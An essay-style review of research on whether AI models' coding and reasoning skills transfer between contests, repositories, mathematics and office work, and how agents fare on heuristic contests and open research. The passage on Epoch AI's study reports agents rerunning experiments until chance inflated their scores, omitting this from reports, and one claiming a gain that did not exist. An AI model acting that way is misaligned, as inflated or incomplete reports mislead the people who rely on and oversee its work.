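Training on 9,800 contest problems raised contest programming scores but had almost no effect on repository work. The paper attributes differences this small to chance. Training on repository work raised repository scores and left contest scores unchanged. This is what one would expect if the two skills do not have to improve together.

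However, the experiment may understate transfer. The models had already been trained on about 127,000 examples of repository repairs before the contest stage, so contest practice may have had little to add. Their contest scores also rose by only about three points, so even complete transfer would have produced a modest gain. Finally, the repository test followed a fixed procedure for finding the relevant files, writing a repair and testing it, so it could not show whether contest practice had affected the models' ability to choose tools or plan their own work.

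More surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that training on human preferences raised contest programming scores by 9 to 11 points, more than the contest stage did, without using any contest problems. According to the paper, this training made the models less wordy and repetitive, which helps when a solution has to fit within a length limit. Concision therefore did transfer to contest problems, though neither contests nor repository tests are designed to measure it.

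Mathematics practice raised repository scores at least as much as contest programming practice did, though both effects were small. On LiveCodeBench, mathematics practice helped one of the models mainly with problems about mathematics, graphs and geometry, and did little for problems about text strings and data structures. Contest programming practice helped that model with nearly every topic.

### From repositories to mathematics

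If contests and software share a general reasoning skill, training a model on software should also improve its mathematics. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports from public software projects. The model read a report and the relevant files, then proposed a change. It received a reward of −1 if the format was wrong. Otherwise, the reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the text of its change matched the one the project had accepted.

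The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7% after training. But the grading program accepted answers only in a particular format, which the original model often failed to use. When Wei and colleagues also accepted another common format, the original model scored 70.9% and the trained model still scored 73.7%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain therefore came from formatting, and the improvement in mathematics was about 3 points.

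Transfer to other coding tasks was uneven. Accuracy at predicting a short program's output rose from 62% to 76%, while scores on tasks that use software libraries did not change. A version trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning also got better at tracing programs but got worse at writing functions and using libraries. Software practice seems able to strengthen the skill of tracing a program step by step. That skill may also help in contests, but Wei and colleagues did not test the model on programming contest problems.

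### Habits learned on long tasks

Other experiments suggest that models can learn ways of working, such as checking results, and apply them to unfamiliar tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 repository-level tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The reward for each repository task was the share of requested checks the model passed, or zero if its change broke any tested existing behaviour.

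The model improved on all six agentic coding tests. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, where the model must build whole systems that can take hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the gains could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is statistically significant.

Before training, the model often came close to solving DeepSWE tasks, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task, the new feature had to work for functions with and without names. The untrained model handled only functions without names, and it tested only those. The trained model first tried the named example from the instructions, then several other forms. In another task, the trained model had to write a file decompressor but had no compressed files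 to test it on, so it first wrote a compressor.

These examples come from tasks that the model solved only after training, so they show how it succeeded but not how often it behaves this way. They also don't show that contest practice would teach the same habits. Contest programming hides its tests and provides no solution to copy, so it could reward careful checking, but it doesn't reward leaving old features intact. Mehta and colleagues did not test their model on contests or mathematics.

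Transfer can also come from work unrelated to software. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model ran a standard test program in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%. It also reread less of what it had already seen, and its changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

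Similar improvements appeared in office work and software. In an office task, the original model took 44 history books from part of a library catalogue without checking whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model first compared two views of the file and found 347 entries. In a software task, the original model replaced some old functions without looking for code that still used them. The trained model searched for that code and updated it.

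This is one training run on one model. It began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 attempts by Kimi K2.6, so some of the better habits may have come from imitating Kimi rather than from the office tasks. Both studies come from Surge AI, a data company that built the training tasks and has a commercial interest in showing that they are widely useful.

### Evidence for each skill

Neither of Epoch AI's worlds fits all of these results. Mathematics practice raised programming scores and office work helped with software, which would not have happened in a purely contingent world. In a purely deep world, mathematics practice would not have made a model worse at legal and medical questions, and contest programming would have done more for repository scores. Transfer seems to depend on whether two tasks require the same steps. Contest problems and repository work both involve code, but repository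 work may have more in common with an office task in which an agent has to search files and check its results.

Most of these experiments used small models. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, but the largest in their comparison had 32 billion parameters.

Judging whether a question is worth asking is the hardest skill to train this way, because no program can quickly check the answer. Contest practice doesn't reward it, since the problems are already chosen. The closest evidence is an experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which ordinary training on solvable problems raised a small model's AIME score but made it worse at handling problems with missing information.

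| Skill | Evidence of transfer | Strength | Where evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insight | Contest practice raised scores on new programming contests (Ficek and colleagues) | Strong between contests | Research-level problems |
| Long deduction | Mathematics practice raised scores on contest programming and science questions (Huan and colleagues) | Moderate, and dependent on the training method | Proofs longer than contest solutions |
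| Checking one's work | Repository and office practice led to better checking on new software tasks (Mehta and colleagues; Ritchie and colleagues) | Moderate, but not from contest practice | Whether contest practice has the same effect |
| Tool use | Office practice improved scores on unfamiliar tool-use tests, in one case from 22% to 32% (Ritchie and colleagues) | Moderate, but from one training run without contest problems | Any effect of contest practice |
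| Finding one's way in a codebase | Office practice led to less rereading and more edits to the right files (Ritchie and colleagues); contest practice barely changed repository scores (*Nemotron-Cascade*) | Weak to moderate from office practice | Contest practice followed by a test in which the model searches the codebase itself |
| Judging a question's worth | None | None | All of these experiments |

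## Do open-ended contests come closer to real work?

In some contests nobody knows the best answer, and judges rank the entries by score. OpenAI narrowly finished second in the most prestigious of these contests in 2025 and won it clearly in 2026. Such contests come closer to real work than olympiads because they often last longer and contestants get no signal that they have finished. But contestants still get a complete description of the task and an exact score for each attempt. AI agents have done much worse on research projects where the score was noisy or missing.

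### A delivery route that nobody can perfect

AtCoder holds 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year, each with about 1,000 participants, according to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025). Short contests last about four hours and long ones last one or two weeks.

In one past task, about food delivery, a program receives a map with 1,000 orders, each with a pickup point and a drop-off point. It has to choose 50 orders and plan a route that starts and ends at a depot and reaches each pickup point before the matching drop-off. The score is the length of the route, and shorter is better. The program has two seconds per map. It cannot check every route in that time, because there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the orders and, for each choice, about 10¹⁴³ valid ways to arrange the 100 stops.

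A contestant might start with a greedy method, which always goes to the nearest permitted stop, and then improve the route by simulated annealing. In this technique, the program makes small random changes and keeps those that shorten the route. It also keeps some that lengthen it, with probability

e^(−d/T),

where d is the added distance and T is a number that the program gradually lowers. If a change adds 10 units, the program keeps it 37% of the time when T is 10 but less than 1% of the time when T is 2. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program leave a route that no single small change can improve.

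Contestants spend the remaining hours experimenting. They can recalculate only the parts of the route that change, so the program tests far more changes in two seconds. They can also add new kinds of change, such as replacing a chosen order with one of the 950 others. AtCoder provides a tool that draws the routes, and each submission immediately gets a score on 50 to 300 hidden maps. In long contests, the final ranking uses a larger set of new maps, so contestants gain nothing by tuning a program to the first set.

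Any valid route earns a score, so a contestant here can always hand in something, unlike someone trying to prove a false conjecture. The difficulty is deciding when to stop improving one method and try another, since a route that looks good may still be far from the best. Researchers and engineers face similar decisions.

### From second place to a clear win

The 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals included a ten-hour heuristic contest with a single task. Contestants could make a new submission every five minutes, and the final ranking used fresh inputs (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, 2025). OpenAI's model ran without human help under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

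The model led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak overtook it near the end. He scored about 1.81 trillion points to its 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The margin means little by itself, because the points come from a formula specific to that task.

In December 2025, ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, finished first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. The four-hour task was to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples, machines that produce those machines, and so on. The agent made 4,773 calls to the models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the run cost about $1,300.

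Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method seemed to require insight gained from experiments. He found no sign of that insight in the agent's logs and thought people had still done better on the greedy part. But the agent tried a vast number of variations and found a clever form of simulated annealing that he had not anticipated. This method could rebuild large parts of a plan at once, which helped it escape plans that small changes could not improve.

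Sakana AI says the result proves that AI is capable of original scientific discovery. Nochide's comments support the narrower conclusion that a huge number of scored attempts can make up for missing insight. The agent had also done worse in earlier contests, and its overall rating would have put it 66th among active contestants.

AtCoder held the 2026 heuristic final over two days and accepted no submissions overnight. It offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat OpenAI's agent (*World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026). According to Understanding AI, it also chose a problem designed to help humans. Dębiak said the system "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. OpenAI's system won the algorithm final the next day.

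### Forty past tasks in ALE-Bench

Sakana AI and AtCoder turned 40 past heuristic tasks into a benchmark called ALE-Bench. A model can test programs, view the results and submit an entry, as a contestant would. The benchmark ranks the entry among the original human entries and converts that rank into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500.

Imajuku and colleagues first tested models without a long series of revisions:

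| Entrant | Average performance | Tasks with performance of 1,600 or more | Tasks with performance of 2,000 or more | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,044 | 5.0% | 0% | 1,456 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 860 | 2.5% | 0% | 1,328 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 5.0% | 0% | 1,373 |
| Human average | 1,260 | 23.8% | 8.5% | 1,414 |

OpenAI's o3 has a higher rating than the average contestant but a lower average performance. AtCoder designed its rating to encourage contestants to take risks, so one excellent result can raise it a lot. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using average performance to judge AI. The same problem affects ALE-Agent's 66th place, which is also based on a rating.

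With four hours to revise their programs, ordinary models did about as well as the median human contestant, while an early version of ALE-Agent reached the top 6.8%. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that a person revises an entry at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while an AI system can revise it about 100 times. The agent did worse in two-week contests, and it sometimes kept improving parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

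These results are for models from early 2025, and the 2026 final suggests that the best current systems would do far better. The tasks come from past contests, so newer models may also have seen published solutions in training, a problem the live contests avoid.

### Programs that compete in CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) gave models a goal instead of a detailed task. Each model maintains a program that plays a game such as poker or a tank battle. In every round, an agent has up to 30 steps to edit its program, and then the programs play each other. The agent receives the game logs but remembers nothing else from earlier rounds unless it has written notes in its codebase. The model that wins more of the 15 rounds wins the tournament.

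The researchers ran 1,680 tournaments with eight models and six games, and calculated Elo ratings like those in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Model | Overall rating | Best game | Worst game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | Core War, 1,641 | Poker, 1,248 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | Poker, 1,599 | Core War, 1,199 |
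| o3 | 1,343 | Halite, 1,576 | Poker, 1,277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,223 | RobotRumble, 1,361 | RoboCode, 1,033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,200 | Poker, 1,429 | Core War, 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,125 | RoboCode, 1,315 | Poker, 978 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1,004 | Core War, 1,170 | Halite, 824 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | RobotRumble, 1,057 | Halite, 784 |

By this formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should beat GPT-5 in 54% of tournaments and Qwen3-Coder in 93%. But the ranking depends heavily on the game, since GPT-5's best game was Claude's worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's program.

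Claude won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those right after a loss. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an inability to rethink a failing strategy. But part of the drop comes from the strength of the opponents. For example, a model that won 90% of rounds against weak opponents and 50% against strong ones, and met both equally often, would win 70% overall. Because most of its losses would be to strong opponents, it would win only 57% of the rounds that follow a loss, even if it adapted perfectly well.

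The logs provide better evidence. Models often invented reasons for a loss or changed their code without testing whether the change helped. Their codebases also became messier and more repetitive over time. In CodeClash, messy code matters only if it causes a model to lose games, whereas a company has to pay people to work with it for years.

### Why an exact score helps so much

Heuristic contests have no known best answer, and the 2026 final lasted two days, yet AI won clearly. So neither a long task nor the lack of a known best answer is enough to prevent current systems from doing well. But as in olympiads, contestants get a complete problem statement, start from scratch and receive an exact score.

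A contest can also start from existing software. In Japan's ISUCON, teams compete to speed up a web service, which in 2026 was a photo-sharing site already running on five servers. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), written by one of the task's designers, explains that the organisers placed no limits on AI use and made the task unusually complex because they expected teams to use it. But teams could still check their score to see whether a change had helped.

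An exact score is probably the most valuable of the three features, because it makes repeated attempts useful. If each revision has a 1% chance of improving an entry, a person who makes 12 revisions has an 11% chance of at least one improvement, and an AI system that makes 100 has a 63% chance. The AI system benefits from its extra revisions only if it can use the score to find an improved one. If it had to pick one of the 100 at random, its chance of picking an improvement would be only 1%.

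### A research task with a noisy score

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new method for training AI models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' results with SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

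Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It also seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 reported a gain. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but they already knew about SDPO. Neither matched the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

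The agents did have a score here, but each measurement required training a model, and the results varied by chance. Both Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical experiments until luck made a method look better. If results have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that picking the best rerun would inflate their scores. Sol's report did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

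AtCoder scores submissions on new inputs at the end of long contests, which reduces the reward for this kind of luck. The agents are less useful in research because someone has to check their work.

### Research projects with no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data that differs from what was expected. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

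The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting unusual data and concluded that no such detector could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

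Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent made many of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But their main criticisms, such as hand-picked data and conclusions the experiments did not support, do not depend on that preference.

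### Missing scores, poor judgement or older models?

| Task | Complete statement? | Fresh start? | Feedback on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic contest | Yes | Yes | Fast, exact score |
| CodeClash | A goal and the rules of a game | Starter code, then the model's own | Result against one opponent |
| ISUCON | Yes | No, an existing service | Score |
| Epoch AI's training task | A target to beat | No, an existing method | Slow, noisy score |
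| Kirgis and colleagues' projects | Only a research question | Yes | Written reviews by AI |

Results were worst on the tasks in the last two rows, where feedback was least reliable, but these tasks also differ from the contests in other ways.

The agents in the Kirgis study could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave serious faults about as much weight as minor ones. More feedback of this kind would probably not have helped unless the agents had also been better at judging which criticisms mattered.

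Judgement matters even when a task has an exact score. When the company Prime Intellect gave agents a research task with a score to improve, the models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results, and none found a fundamentally new method.

The missing score and poor judgement are therefore probably connected. In an AtCoder contest, an agent with weak judgement can try thousands of variations and keep the best, as ALE-Agent did. In a research project, each attempt may take hours and nothing reliably shows which one is best, so the agent has to judge beforehand which attempts are worth making. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same question with and without an automatic score.

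The age of the models matters too. Kirgis and colleagues found that more reasoning improved the agents' papers, and they pointed to a related weakness in older models, which did not get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models do improve substantially with practice on that game. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may help explain its poor result in Epoch AI's study.

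Newer models still fall short on work without an exact score. Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee.
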